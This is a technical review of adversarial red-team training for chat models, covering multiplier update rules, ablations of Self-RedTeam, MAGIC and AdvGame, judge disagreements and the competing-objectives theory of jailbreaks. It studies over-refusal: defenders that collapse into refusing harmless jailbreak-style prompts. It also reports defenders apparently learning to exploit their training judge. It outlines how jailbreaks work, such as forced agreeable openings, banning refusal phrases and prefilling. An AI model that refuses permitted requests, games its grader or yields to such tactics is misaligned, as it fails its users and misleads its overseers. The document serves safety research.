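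A stricter limit can remove every useful option. If the limit were −2, a single successful attack would exceed it, and the multiplier would rise for as long as the defender answered anything in the disputed style. Lagrangian theory usually assumes Slater's condition, which requires that some policy stay strictly below the limit. Peng and colleagues note that this condition may fail when every response has to be safe. With an average limit of 0, the condition is easy to satisfy, since a policy that always refuses is enough. Training can therefore converge to a policy within the limit and still end in refusal collapse.

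Even a multiplier that works as intended leaves no safety margin. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, prove that when a riskier policy would earn more reward, the best permitted policy has a cost exactly at the limit. If its cost were lower, mixing in some of the riskier policy would earn more reward without exceeding the limit. With a limit of 0, for instance, a policy with an average cost of −1.4 could be mixed with one at +1.0 until the riskier policy handled 58% of prompts. Any improvement in the attacker then pushes the cost over the limit, so a developer who expects the attacker to improve should set the limit below the harm rate they can tolerate.

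### PID control

Stooke and colleagues respond to oscillation by adding two terms to the multiplier:

λ = max(0, *K*_P Δ + *K*_I *I* + *K*_D ∂)

Here Δ is the current average cost minus the limit, *I* is the running total of Δ, kept at zero or above, and ∂ is the increase in cost since the last update, or zero if the cost fell. The proportional term *K*_P Δ responds to the present violation and disappears when the violation ends. The derivative term *K*_D ∂ responds to a rise in cost before *I* has built up. With *K*_P and *K*_D set to zero, this is the ordinary rule.

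The table applies both rules to the costs from the first example, with *K*_I at 0.1 and the other two constants at 0.2.

| Update | Average cost | Multiplier, ordinary rule | Multiplier, PID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.4 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| 1 | +1.0 | 1.10 | 1.78 |
| 2 | +1.0 | 1.20 | 1.40 |
| 10 | +1.0 | 2.00 | 2.20 |
| 13 | −1.4 | 1.88 | 1.60 |
| 20 | −1.4 | 0.90 | 0.62 |

PID responds to the new attack at once and relaxes sooner when the attack stops working. In real training, the earlier penalty should also shorten the attack, an effect this comparison leaves out. But PID is sensitive to noise, and one unlucky batch can cause a burst of training towards refusal, so Stooke and colleagues smoothed the proportional and derivative terms.

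In tests on simulated robots that had to reach goals while avoiding hazards, the ordinary rule for updating the multiplier made costs oscillate or overshoot the limit in most environments. Updating the multiplier faster reduced the oscillations but also the reward, because the penalty swung between extremes. Adding proportional control damped the oscillations across a wide range of learning rates and kept rewards high. Adding a derivative term removed the overshoot in one example.

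These results address only part of the dispute, because the hazards did not adapt to the robot. The convergence proofs that Stooke and colleagues cite require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy, which allows many violations before the penalty takes full effect. That requirement conflicts with the need to respond quickly to a changing attacker.

### Fixed penalties and direct solutions

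Pandit and colleagues use a fixed penalty that applies only while the average cost is over the limit, so there is no running total to build up or wear off. In the first example, the penalty would switch on at update 1 and off at update 12. Below the limit, training rewards only helpfulness, which pushes the defender back towards the limit, so some switching on and off is likely. The developer must also choose the size of the penalty before seeing the attacks, and it does not increase if it is too small to bring the defender back within the limit. Harmless prompts in a batch can lower the average cost enough to keep the penalty off.

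Peng and colleagues' penalty, by contrast, never decreases. It rises with the average of the positive costs, which is 0.4 in the example even when only 10% of attacks succeed. A learning attacker will almost always find some attacks that succeed, so the penalty would eventually reach its cap and stay there.

That need not cause collapse, because the algorithm divides the training objective for unsafe responses by 1 + λ but not the one for safe responses. In the example, the effective penalty for a jailbroken response therefore levels off at about 4 points, and the refusal threshold levels off at 3/7, or 43%. This estimate ignores the method's separate scaling factors for reward and cost.

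Computing the multiplier more directly can also shorten the delay. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finishes updating it before each policy update, though on a fixed safety dataset. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues avoid gradual tracking in LARA, which chooses among sampled answers and solves directly for the multiplier λ. A developer could collect a batch of fresh attacks and solve for λ again whenever the attacker changed. However, the model's weights would not learn from the new attacks, and the new λ would be only as good as that batch.

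### Experiments with attackers and multipliers

The closest test is in robot control. Liu, Guo and colleagues trained simulated cars, drones and four-legged robots to run fast or in circles without breaking safety limits. An attacker altered the robot's observations within a fixed range to cause violations. In each epoch, the robot trained under attack with a PID-controlled multiplier, and then the attacker updated against the new policy.

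The table compares these robots with robots trained by the same multiplier method but without an attacker. Cost measures safety violations when the attacker tries to maximise them, averaged over five training runs.

| Task | Reward without attack, ordinary training | Reward without attack, adversarial training | Change | Cost under attack, ordinary | Cost under attack, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
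| Car, run | 561 | 506 | −10% | 184.0 | 0.0 |
| Drone, run | 346 | 263 | −24% | 79.0 | 3.0 |
| Ant, run | 703 | 615 | −12% | 65.6 | 2.2 |
| Car, circle | 447 | 270 | −40% | 38.6 | 1.4 |
| Drone, circle | 707 | 310 | −56% | 24.1 | 0.9 |
| Ant, circle | 187 | 122 | −35% | 67.4 | 1.9 |

A multiplier can therefore cope with a changing attacker, but the robots lost 10% to 56% of their reward when no attack was present. That loss resembles over-refusal, since the robots gave up useful performance to stay clear of the limit. The comparison does not show whether a fixed weight would have done better or worse, because every version used a multiplier. The attacker's power was also bounded, whereas a language-model attacker can rewrite a prompt in any way that keeps its meaning.

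The researchers increased the attack range gradually, because a strong attacker at the start could make the robot too conservative. A few robots still collapsed, earning almost no reward and incurring no cost. They were trained with a rival method that penalises the policy for acting differently on true and altered observations. The successful robots were trained with the same multiplier, so the multiplier alone is unlikely to be the cause.

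Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) argue in *TCRL* that a robot trained against one fixed attack strategy is poorly prepared for other attackers, so they apply the limit to an estimate of the worst-case cost. Across four control tasks, this cut the cost under attack by a factor of up to 190. A language-model version could apply the limit to the worst of several attempts at each request. If ten attempts succeeded independently, a limit of one third on the chance that at least one succeeds would allow each attempt a success rate of about 4%.

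*RedRFT* (2025) gives direct evidence that the multiplier can oscillate when a language model is trained, although there the multiplier limits the attacker. GPT-2, a small model, learned to write prompts that provoke toxic text, under a limit on how much gibberish it could produce. With a badly chosen learning rate, the ordinary update made the multiplier oscillate severely and destabilised training.

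A replacement update based on a cross-entropy loss steadied the multiplier and reduced the gibberish while keeping toxicity high. This update responds only to whether the limit is broken, and its formula keeps the multiplier between 0 and 1. For a defender with the costs in the first example, a ceiling of 1 would stop the refusal threshold from falling below 50%, but it could also leave the limit permanently broken.

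### An experiment that would settle the dispute

A decisive test would train one chat model against a learning attacker, with half of the seed prompts harmless, and change only the rule for weighting harm:

- several fixed weights, including the best one in hindsight
- the ordinary multiplier with one limit over the whole batch
- the ordinary multiplier with the limit on attack prompts only
- PID control with the limit on attack prompts only
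- two multipliers, one for harm on attacks and one for refusals of harmless prompts
- Pandit and colleagues' fixed penalty

Researchers should test each rule against a frozen attacker, a co-trained attacker, and a stronger attacker that they introduce at a set step and later withdraw. The withdrawal matters most for over-refusal, because it shows whether compliance returns after the stronger attacker is gone.

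At every checkpoint, the researchers would record the multiplier, the success rate of fresh attacks, and compliance on held-out harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks. A test set of 250 prompts is too small, since at 90% compliance the margin of error is almost four percentage points either way. Each rule would also need several training runs, because oscillation makes the final result depend on when training stops. A newly trained attacker should then test the finished models.

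The multiplier would be justified if a single setting matched the best fixed weight on both error rates at every attack strength, and if compliance recovered after the attack was withdrawn. If compliance stayed low after the multiplier had fallen, the cause would be the defender's learned behavior, and a better update rule alone would not fix it.

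## Which components prevent refusal collapse in controlled comparisons

The most direct evidence on which components keep a defender helpful comes from ablations, experiments that remove parts of a method and measure what changes. The Self-RedTeam, MAGIC and AdvGame papers each report ablations, but their results conflict in places, partly because they started from different baselines. No study has isolated the effect of the Lagrange multiplier in adversarial training.

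### Training without an attacker

Wen and colleagues compared MAGIC with three reduced versions. The first trained the defender on plain prompts with no attacker. The second kept the attacker fixed after its preparatory fine-tuning on disguised prompts. The third let the attacker learn but skipped that fine-tuning. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on WildJailbreak's adversarially framed harmful prompts, compliance on its jailbreak-style harmless prompts, compliance on XSTest, and the AlpacaEval win rate.

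| Model and training | ASR | Compliance, jailbreak-style | Compliance, XSTest | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 70.1% | 99.2% | 94.0% | 33.7 |
| Plain prompts, no attacker | 2.4% | 49.6% | 99.6% | 34.5 |
| Fixed, prepared attacker | 12.7% | 91.6% | 81.2% | 23.5 |
| Learning, unprepared attacker | 8.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 28.2 |
| Full MAGIC | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% | 33.2 |
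| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 65.9% | 99.2% | 90.8% | 24.2 |
| Plain prompts, no attacker | 7.3% | 51.2% | 96.4% | 9.3 |
| Fixed, prepared attacker | 2.8% | 68.0% | 74.4% | 19.3 |
| Learning, unprepared attacker | 4.1% | 84.0% | 87.6% | 25.7 |
| Full MAGIC | 28.1% | 95.6% | 96.4% | 24.1 |

Without an attacker, both models refused about half of the jailbreak-style harmless prompts. The paper's main text mentions only plain harmful prompts in this run's training data, but the appendix also lists plain harmless ones. The scores support the appendix, because a defender rewarded only on harmful prompts would have had no reason to answer 99.6% of XSTest's questions. The main text also gives this run an ASR of 12.7% on Qwen instead of 2.4%, which may be a copying error, since 12.7% is the figure for the fixed attacker.

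If the appendix is right, training on plain harmless prompts kept the defender from refusing plain harmless requests, but not harmless requests written in jailbreak style. The defender had never seen that style in training and apparently extended its refusals to anything that looked suspicious.

Self-RedTeam's ablations include almost the same experiment, with a very different result. Its "defender-only" version trained on WildJailbreak's plain prompts, half of them harmless, and its appendix implies that the prompts were not rewritten. Liu and colleagues found that compliance on jailbreak-style harmless prompts fell only from 99.2% to 98.5% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 98.4% to 95.2% on Llama-3.1-8B. The defender was also much easier to attack, with attacks succeeding 59.4% of the time on Qwen and 34.5% on Llama.

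The training settings may explain the gap. Self-RedTeam penalises drift from the original model and starts with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. MAGIC sets the drift penalty to zero and uses a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. Its learning algorithm also rescales rewards within each small group of responses, which can turn a slight preference for refusing into a strong training signal. Neither paper varied these settings separately. If they are the cause, training on plain prompts does not cause collapse by itself, and the strength of the updates matters as much as the data.

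The supervised experiments in *WildTeaming at Scale* produced a result similar to Self-RedTeam's. A model trained only on plain prompts refused few harmless prompts written in a jailbreak style, but most attacks succeeded against it. Training on plain data therefore doesn't determine how a defender will treat disguised prompts, and some training runs produce defenders that refuse them while others produce defenders that comply.

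### A learning attacker

In MAGIC, letting the prepared attacker keep learning raised compliance on jailbreak-style harmless prompts from 91.6% to 96.8% on Qwen and from 68.0% to 95.6% on Llama, but it also raised the attack success rate by 7 points on Qwen and 25 on Llama. The attacker had the opposite effect in Self-RedTeam, where Liu and colleagues trained five models with and without an attacker, then repeated each comparison with a supervised loss on ordinary data. In all ten pairs, the attacker lowered both the attack success rate (by 5 to 28 points) and compliance on jailbreak-style harmless prompts (by 0.5 to 10 points).

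These results are compatible because the comparisons use different baselines. Self-RedTeam's baseline had no disguised prompts, so adding an attacker mostly taught the defender to recognise jailbreaks. MAGIC's baseline already had a capable attacker, but a fixed attacker repeats the same kinds of disguise, and the defender can learn to refuse those disguises even in harmless prompts. When the attacker is also trained, it can look for harmless prompts that the defender wrongly refuses, and the defender has to learn to stop refusing them.

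Paulus and colleagues trained AdvGame's weaker, fixed attacker only to produce correctly formatted output. Replacing it with one that learns lowered the attack success rate on Qwen from 16.6% to 8.5%.

The attacker's preparation also mattered. MAGIC's fine-tuning data for the attacker included 20,000 harmless prompts with adversarial rewrites, which presumably helped it write convincing look-alikes. With a learning attacker, this preparation raised Llama's compliance on harmless jailbreak-style prompts from 84.0% to 95.6%, but it also raised the attack success rate from 4.1% to 28.1%. If half of the jailbreak-style prompts are harmful, this is worthwhile only if a false refusal is at least twice as bad as a harmful answer.

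The lack of plain prompts in training may also explain the low XSTest scores with a fixed attacker. In MAGIC's games, the attacker rewrites every seed, so the defender trains only on disguised prompts. Self-RedTeam leaves half of the defender's seeds unchanged, and its XSTest compliance stayed near or above the original level on all four models that began with their safety training intact. But no ablation varies the share of plain prompts, and full MAGIC kept its XSTest score without using any in its games.

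Training against an attacker that learns does not guarantee that a model will still answer harmless prompts. Paulus and colleagues tested a published model trained with lifelong safety alignment, which alternates between training an attacker and a defender. Attacks on the model succeeded only 0.1% of the time on WildJailbreak, but it answered just 11.2% of the harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks.

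### Hidden reasoning and the supervised loss

In most versions of Self-RedTeam, the attacker and defender both write private reasoning before their public output. Liu and colleagues report that this reasoning is critical for Llama, which complies with 93.6% of harmless jailbreak-style prompts under the full method and 52.8% without the reasoning. But the version without reasoning also lacks the supervised loss, so the comparison changes two components. The table separates them. All the versions have a learning attacker, and the last model in the table is a Llama whose safety training other developers had removed.

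| Model and training | ASR | Compliance, jailbreak-style | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, neither component | 30.8% | 94.8% | 37.7 |
| with reasoning | 27.2% | 95.5% | 21.0 |
| with reasoning and supervised loss | 37.2% | 96.9% | 38.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, neither component | 2.4% | 52.8% | 23.3 |
| with reasoning | 14.0% | 85.2% | 17.7 |
| with reasoning and supervised loss | 21.4% | 93.6% | 21.4 |
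| Llama without safety training, neither component | 6.2% | 47.0% | 13.7 |
| with reasoning | 53.6% | 91.8% | 10.5 |
| with reasoning and supervised loss | 24.0% | 80.6% | 16.3 |

Reasoning alone raised Llama's compliance by 32 points, and the supervised loss added another 8. On Qwen2.5-14B, reasoning changed compliance by less than a point. Reasoning also made both Llama models easier to attack.

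The ablation removes reasoning from both the attacker and the defender, so it does not show whose reasoning matters. Without reasoning, the attacker wrote less varied attacks than in any other version. A defender that repeatedly sees the same disguises could learn to refuse any prompt that uses them, so the attacker's reasoning may matter more than the defender's.

In MAGIC, making the defender reason appears to reduce its compliance with harmless prompts. MAGIC's standard design has only the attacker reason. When Wen and colleagues required the defender to reason too, Qwen2.5-7B's compliance fell from 96.8% to 80.8% on jailbreak-style harmless prompts and from 94.5% to 65.2% on XSTest. The main text reports higher compliance for the same version, at 90.0% and 70.0%. Wen and colleagues say the required format reduces the general ability of models not built to reason this way.

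The supervised loss mainly protects answer quality. On Qwen2.5-14B, it raised the AlpacaEval score from 21.0 to 38.1, slightly above the original model's 36.9. The drop in quality on this model came with the reasoning format, since the version without reasoning scored 37.7 with no supervised loss. The supervised examples probably repaired the damage by pairing good answers with reasoning in that format. Liu and colleagues attribute the lost quality more broadly to the game reward.

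The supervised loss had a smaller and less consistent effect on refusals. On Qwen2.5-14B, it raised compliance by 1.4 points but also raised ASR by 10 points. On the Llama without safety training, it lowered compliance by 11 points. XSTest compliance did not rise on any of the five models.

### Comparisons, averaging and the learning rule

Paulus and colleagues removed three components of AdvGame, one at a time, on Qwen2.5-7B:

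- They kept the attacker fixed instead of training it.
- They had the judge score each response separately instead of comparing two side by side.
- They generated training text with the current models instead of a moving average of their weights.

The moving average gives the newest weights 5% of the total at each step, so a change in the weights takes about 14 steps to have half its effect. This slows adversarial training and keeps either model from changing too much in response to the other's latest change.

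The table gives ASR on three sets of adversarial prompts and the score on Arena-Hard, a general helpfulness test with difficult questions. DAN is a collection of jailbreaks that people have posted online.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 61.3 |
| Fixed attacker | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% | 61.8 |
| Separate scores | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% | 56.3 |
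| No averaging | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% | 60.6 |

Averaging and side-by-side comparison were both important for safety. Separate scores gave better-looking reward curves than the full method but worse benchmark results. Paulus and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had learned to exploit the judge.

The ablation omits compliance, so it does not show whether any of these components prevents over-refusal. The versions with components removed could have a higher ASR simply because they refuse less. Arena-Hard would not reveal a difference in over-refusal, since ordinary questions seldom provoke false refusals.

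Paulus and colleagues report compliance for three learning rules. DPO, which the full method uses, and identity preference optimisation (IPO) both learn from comparisons, while GRPO learns from scores.

| Learning rule | Qwen, ASR | Qwen, compliance, jailbreak-style | Llama, ASR | Llama, compliance, jailbreak-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 8.5% | 94.4% | 6.4% | 69.9% |
| IPO | 7.8% | 91.6% | 6.3% | 78.8% |
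| GRPO | 22.3% | 93.6% | 1.5% | 45.6% |

Llama trained with GRPO refused more than half of the jailbreak-style harmless prompts, even though its training included harmless seeds, a separate learning attacker, and a reward for that attacker whenever the defender deflected a harmless request. Those components are therefore not enough to prevent severe over-refusal.

IPO was 9 points better than DPO on Llama at the same ASR, and the mathematics suggests why. Let *r* be the change in the log-odds of refusing instead of answering, relative to the original model. If refusing wins a share *w* of comparisons and β is the weight on drift, the standard forms of the two losses are lowest at

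- DPO: *r* = ln(*w*/(1 − *w*))/β
- IPO: *r* = (*w* − ½)/β

With the earlier figures of *w* = 0.6 and β = 0.1, DPO multiplies the odds of refusing by about 58. IPO gives *r* = 1 and multiplies them by only about 2.7, so a weak preference for refusing should shift behaviour much less under IPO than under DPO. The result on Qwen does not support this explanation, because IPO's compliance there was about 3 points lower than DPO's.

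Paulus and colleagues attribute Llama's losses to its attacker. They argue that Qwen is the stronger base model, so its attacker finds more of the harmless prompts that provoke refusals, and the defender learns to answer them. In MAGIC's ablation, preparing the attacker raised compliance by 12 points on Llama and 9 on Qwen, which fits the view that a better attacker helps. Paulus and colleagues note that adding varied harmless prompts in jailbreak form to the training data is a known remedy for weak attackers, but they left it out to study the game by itself.

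### The components that nobody removed

All three teams rely on harmless seeds to prevent blanket refusal, but none of their main ablations removes those seeds or the reward for refusing correctly. Every version of Self-RedTeam, including the one without an attacker, trains on equal numbers of harmful and harmless seeds. The drift penalty, which could explain why the results for MAGIC and Self-RedTeam differ on plain prompts, also has no ablation.

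The best evidence that training on harmless prompts reduces needless refusals therefore comes from outside attacker-defender games. Gupta and colleagues changed only the training mix and cut refusals of jailbreak-style harmless prompts from 83.8% to 49.0%. A matching experiment inside a game would train the same defender three times, with harmless seeds making up 0%, 25% and 50% of the mix. The refusal rule predicts blanket refusal at 0%, and the refusal rates at 25% and 50% would show how much the attacker contributes beyond the data.

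### Different judges, different scores

The three teams grade with different judges, and the same model can score very differently. The table shows how each team scored the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the version trained with Self-RedTeam. Wen et al. and Paulus et al. both downloaded Self-RedTeam's published Qwen model.

| Model and measure | Liu and colleagues (WildGuard) | Wen and colleagues (Qwen3Guard) | Paulus and colleagues (GPT-4o) |
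|---|---|---|---|
| Original, ASR, WildJailbreak | 86.4% | 70.1% | 69.6% |
| Original, compliance, jailbreak-style | 99.2% | 99.2% | 100.0% |
| Original, compliance, XSTest | 94.8% | 94.0% | 82.4% |
| Self-RedTeam, ASR, WildJailbreak | 48.9% | 44.2% | 41.1% |
| Self-RedTeam, compliance, jailbreak-style | 97.9% | 98.0% | 98.4% |
| Self-RedTeam, compliance, XSTest | 96.0% | 90.4% | 82.8% |

Teams report XSTest compliance rates for the same original model that differ by 12 points. Self-RedTeam's effect on XSTest changes from a small gain under WildGuard to a loss of 3.6 points under Qwen3Guard.

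Differences between the judges cannot explain the largest disagreement, because the judges agree on the jailbreak-style harmless prompts. Liu and colleagues report 93.6% compliance on those prompts for their Llama model, while Paulus and colleagues report 72.8%. Liu and colleagues had not released their model, so Paulus and colleagues trained their own copy with the published code. The original Llama scored almost the same in both papers (98.4% and 98.8%), so the two trained models do behave differently. The copy also had a lower ASR (11.5% against 21.4%) and lower AlpacaEval and XSTest scores. Self-RedTeam's balance between safety and helpfulness on Llama therefore seems sensitive to training details, and a developer who uses the published code may not get the published result.

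Older defences show similar discrepancies. Paulus and colleagues found 62.0% XSTest compliance for a published Llama 3 model with latent adversarial training, while Liu and colleagues' Llama 3.1 version answered almost nothing. Circuit breakers complied with 48.4% of jailbreak-style harmless prompts in one paper and 89.2% in the other. Here both the base models and the training runs differ.

Using the same classifier for the training reward and the test score causes a further problem. MAGIC trains with Qwen3Guard, which also grades most of its results. On 320 plain HarmBench requests, the original Qwen2.5-7B had an ASR of 25.0% according to Qwen3Guard and 25.6% according to GPT-4o. After MAGIC training, ASR was 1.9% according to Qwen3Guard and 13.4% according to GPT-4o. Wen and colleagues attribute the gap to GPT-4o's finer and more rigorous grading. The defender may also have learned to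 write answers that Qwen3Guard passes, since the two judges' scores nearly matched before training and diverged afterwards.

Liu and colleagues checked for this problem by grading attacks with judges not used in training. Under HarmBench's classifier, PAIR's success rate against Qwen2.5-7B fell from 30.5% to 18.5%, so the safety gain was not just an artefact of the training judge. The check does not cover false refusals. If a defender learned to give evasive replies that a classifier counts as answers, its compliance score would stay high while its users got frustrated.

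### Saturated benchmarks

On WildJailbreak's jailbreak-style harmless prompts, the original models comply between 98.4% and 100% of the time. This leaves so little room for improvement that the test can detect a drop in compliance but not a gain. A small drop in compliance can also mean a large relative increase in refusals. For example, when compliance for MAGIC's Qwen fell from 99.2% to 96.8%, refusals rose from two to eight out of 250.

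XSTest can miss over-refusal. AdvGame's Llama complied with 98.8% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts before training and 69.9% after, while its XSTest compliance rose from 84.4% to 88.0%. A developer who ran only XSTest would conclude that training had made the model more helpful. Paulus and colleagues explain that XSTest measures sensitivity to alarming words, whereas WildJailbreak's prompts measure sensitivity to the structure of a jailbreak. Similarly, MAGIC's run without an attacker had near-perfect XSTest compliance but refused about half of the harmless jailbreak-style prompts.

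All three teams also take their training seeds from WildJailbreak, so the test prompts resemble the training data in subject and origin. None of them tests compliance on OR-Bench's hard subset, which original models often fail. Their ablations use Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, both from 2024. The problem persists in newer models, as Neuwinger and colleagues' results for Qwen3.5-27B show.

### Small test sets

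Both harmless test sets have 250 prompts, too few to measure many of the reported differences. Take MAGIC's gain on Qwen from letting the attacker learn, from 91.6% (229 prompts answered) to 96.8% (242). If the two scores are treated as independent samples, the calculation is:

1. The difference is 0.968 − 0.916 = 0.052.
2. Its standard error is √(0.968 × 0.032/250 + 0.916 × 0.084/250) ≈ 0.021.
3. The 95% confidence interval is 0.052 ± 1.96 × 0.021, or about 0.011 to 0.093.

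The true gain could be anywhere from 1 to 9 points. Both models answered the same prompts, so a paired analysis could narrow the interval, but that requires the results for each prompt. For the supervised loss on Qwen2.5-14B, compliance rose from 95.5% to 96.9%. The same calculation gives an interval from about −2 to +5 points, so that change could easily be noise. The collapse from 99.2% to 49.6% without an attacker is far too large to be sampling error. Measuring a difference to within one point at these compliance rates would take about 3,000 prompts.

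Attack success rate (ASR) is measured more precisely than compliance because WildJailbreak has 2,000 harmful test prompts. At an ASR of 20%, the margin of error is less than 2 points. An ablation can therefore show a clear safety gain and no apparent change in compliance simply because the compliance test is less precise.

Confidence intervals of this kind also leave out variation between training runs. Liu and colleagues' full method gave Llama 93.6% compliance in the main ablation and 90.8% in their comparison with other defences. MAGIC's Llama has an ASR of 14.7% in the main results and 28.1% in the ablation, although the original model's scores are identical in both tables. That gap is too large to be sampling error, and it changes the judgement about preparing the attacker. With the 14.7% figure, preparation raises compliance by 13 points and ASR by 11, an exchange many developers would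 accept.

### Evidence for each component

| Component | What it protects | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts in the training mix | Compliance | Strong outside the games; no game removed them |
| Harmless prompts in jailbreak style | Compliance on jailbreak-style prompts | Moderate: MAGIC's models lost about half of it without them, Self-RedTeam's less than 5 points |
| Learning attacker | Safety; also compliance when the alternative is a capable fixed attacker | Strong for safety (Self-RedTeam, AdvGame); moderate for compliance (MAGIC only) |
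| Preparing the attacker | Compliance on both kinds of harmless prompt | Moderate: two models, one team, and a higher ASR |
| Hidden reasoning | Compliance on Llama | Conflicting: little effect on Qwen2.5-14B, harmful for MAGIC's defender |
| Supervised loss on ordinary data | Answer quality | Strong for quality when the defender reasons; weak for compliance |
| Side-by-side judging and averaged weights | Safety | Moderate: one model, with no compliance figures |
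| IPO instead of DPO | Compliance on Llama | Weak: one model improved and one got slightly worse |
| Reward for correct refusals | Compliance, in theory | No ablation |
| Penalty on drift | Compliance, in theory | No ablation; it may explain a conflict between two papers |

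## Whether more pressure to help makes jailbreaks easier

Several changes that made defenders answer more harmless prompts also made them easier to attack. Preparing MAGIC's attacker had this effect, as did adding a supervised loss on ordinary data to Self-RedTeam on two models. When Gupta and colleagues mixed in look-alikes, the attack success rate (ASR) rose by two to six points. Some researchers expect this tradeoff because they think many jailbreaks exploit a model's tendency to help. Others think a model that judges intent better can both answer more harmless requests and resist more attacks.

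### The competing-objectives argument

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, start from the fact that developers train chat models towards several goals, including predicting text, following instructions and refusing harmful requests. A jailbreak can set these goals against each other:

1. The attacker adds a harmless-looking instruction about the form of the reply, such as how it should begin or which phrases it may not contain.
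2. The model follows the instruction, because its training penalised it for refusing harmless instructions.
3. Having started to cooperate, the model carries on, because agreement seldom turns into refusal in the text from which it learned to write.

The penalty in step 2 is *b* in the refusal rule, so raising *b* to reduce over-refusal should strengthen this kind of attack. Wei and colleagues trace the conflict to the training objective, using the example of InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model whose objective included a penalty on drift from the base model and a loss on ordinary text. Retain losses and drift penalties are terms of the same kind.

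"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" describes a failure, mismatched generalisation, that has little to do with helpfulness. A model may understand requests in an encoding or unusual format that its safety training never covered. Reducing the pressure to help would not close that gap, but refusal training on those formats might.

"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" (2023) reports tests of 30 attack methods on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful requests based on the two companies' own safety tests. Plain requests almost never worked. The strongest attacks combined several techniques and succeeded on 94% of the requests for GPT-4 and 84% for Claude. For every request, at least one attack worked on each model.

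Two ablations support the argument. Telling GPT-4 to begin with an agreeable opening jailbroke it on 22% of the requests, compared with 6% for a neutral greeting. Forbidding the usual language of refusal jailbroke it on 25%, and reversing those rules jailbroke it on none. With 32 requests, these are differences of five and eight successes. The ablations show that the added instructions matter, but they varied only the prompt, not the training. Wei and colleagues could not retrain either model, so the claim that stronger training for helpfulness would reopen such attacks was an inference.

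Claude v1.3 also shows that refusing more is not enough to prevent jailbreaks. It resisted every role-play attack, apparently because Anthropic had trained it against them, but it also refused a harmless control request in the same format. Other attacks still worked.

### Why pressure on look-alike prompts may differ

The argument treats helpfulness as a single drive, but developers can apply pressure in different ways. Rewarding compliance in general raises *b* on every prompt, which raises the refusal threshold, so the defender starts answering the attacks it was least sure about. If developers instead reward answering harmless prompts that resemble attacks and refusing the attacks themselves, the defender can earn both rewards only by telling the two apart. That should improve its judgement instead of just moving its threshold.

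The conflict also weakens when the model has a safe way to be helpful. Safe-completion training rewards useful partial answers, so the model does not have to choose between following its instructions and refusing outright.

Some defences have improved either helpfulness or safety without hurting the other. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that fine-tuning against attacks that fill a long prompt with examples of bad behaviour significantly reduced over-refusal on OR-Bench. Appropriate refusals rose slightly, but not significantly. Such results show that a gain in helpfulness does not always bring a set loss in safety, or the reverse, though there may still be losses that better training could have avoided.

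### Varying the pressure and attacking the result

Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*. They used reinforcement learning on 2,000 prompts to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to reason before answering. The training rewarded safety on harmful prompts and helpfulness on harmless ones. They trained separate models with harmful prompts making up 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the mix.

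Three of their four attacks (GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR) were adaptive, meaning they optimised their prompts against each trained model. The fourth, PAP, disguises requests with persuasive language and did not adapt to the model. The researchers averaged the results of the four attacks and measured compliance on XSTest.

As the share of harmless training prompts grew, the models refused fewer harmless prompts and the attacks succeeded more often, as the competing-objectives argument predicts. But the total stayed at 2,000 prompts, so each added harmless prompt replaced a harmful one. The weaker safety could therefore come from less refusal training rather than more pressure to help.

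Two comparisons suggest that the trade-off between compliance and safety is not fixed. The reasoning models had a better trade-off than models trained on the same mixes without reasoning. And when Kim and colleagues included OR-Bench prompts that look harmful but aren't among the harmless prompts, refusals fell while safety held steady. Adding these look-alikes improved the trade-off itself, whereas changing the share of harmful prompts mostly exchanged compliance for safety. With an even mix of harmful and harmless prompts, the PAIR attack succeeded on only about 6% of harmful requests. These results come from one small model, and the trade-off may differ in a large one.

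With supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, safety barely changed with the mix, and Kim and colleagues found that the method tended to overfit to the training prompts. A developer who tested different mixes using only supervised fine-tuning might wrongly conclude that making a model more helpful doesn't make it less safe.

The most relevant attack that Zhang, Xu and colleagues ran on their FalseReject models is prefilling, a fixed attack in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply. Prefilling directly exploits step 3 of the competing-objectives argument, so it should have worked better after training on look-alikes if that training had strengthened the model's tendency to continue. But its success rate fell from 33.5% to 27.5% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 40.0% to 31.5% on Llama-3.2-1B, and barely changed on Gemma-2-2B (49.0% to 48.5%). The smaller changes could be chance, and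 the training answers included warnings about unsafe interpretations of the prompts, so they did not teach the models simply to comply.

Xue and colleagues found that reducing needless refusals made the same kind of attack more successful. They trained Llama 2 to refuse even when its reply opens agreeably, using either ordinary instructions or trigger-matched look-alikes of harmful requests as the harmless data. With the look-alikes, the model refused 12% of ordinary dialogue prompts instead of 33%, but prefilled attacks on SorryBench succeeded 25% of the time instead of 18%. Both attack success rates were well below the original model's 48%. These rates are rough because the study counted refusals by key phrases.

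### Fine-tuning on harmless data

In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning a finished model on new tasks, as developers often do, can weaken its safeguards even when the data is harmless. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) recounts that in their experiments, fine-tuning on Alpaca's ordinary instructions reduced refusals, and as few as ten adversarial examples were enough to jailbreak a model. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites later work which found that, among harmless examples, those with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats weakened safeguards the most.

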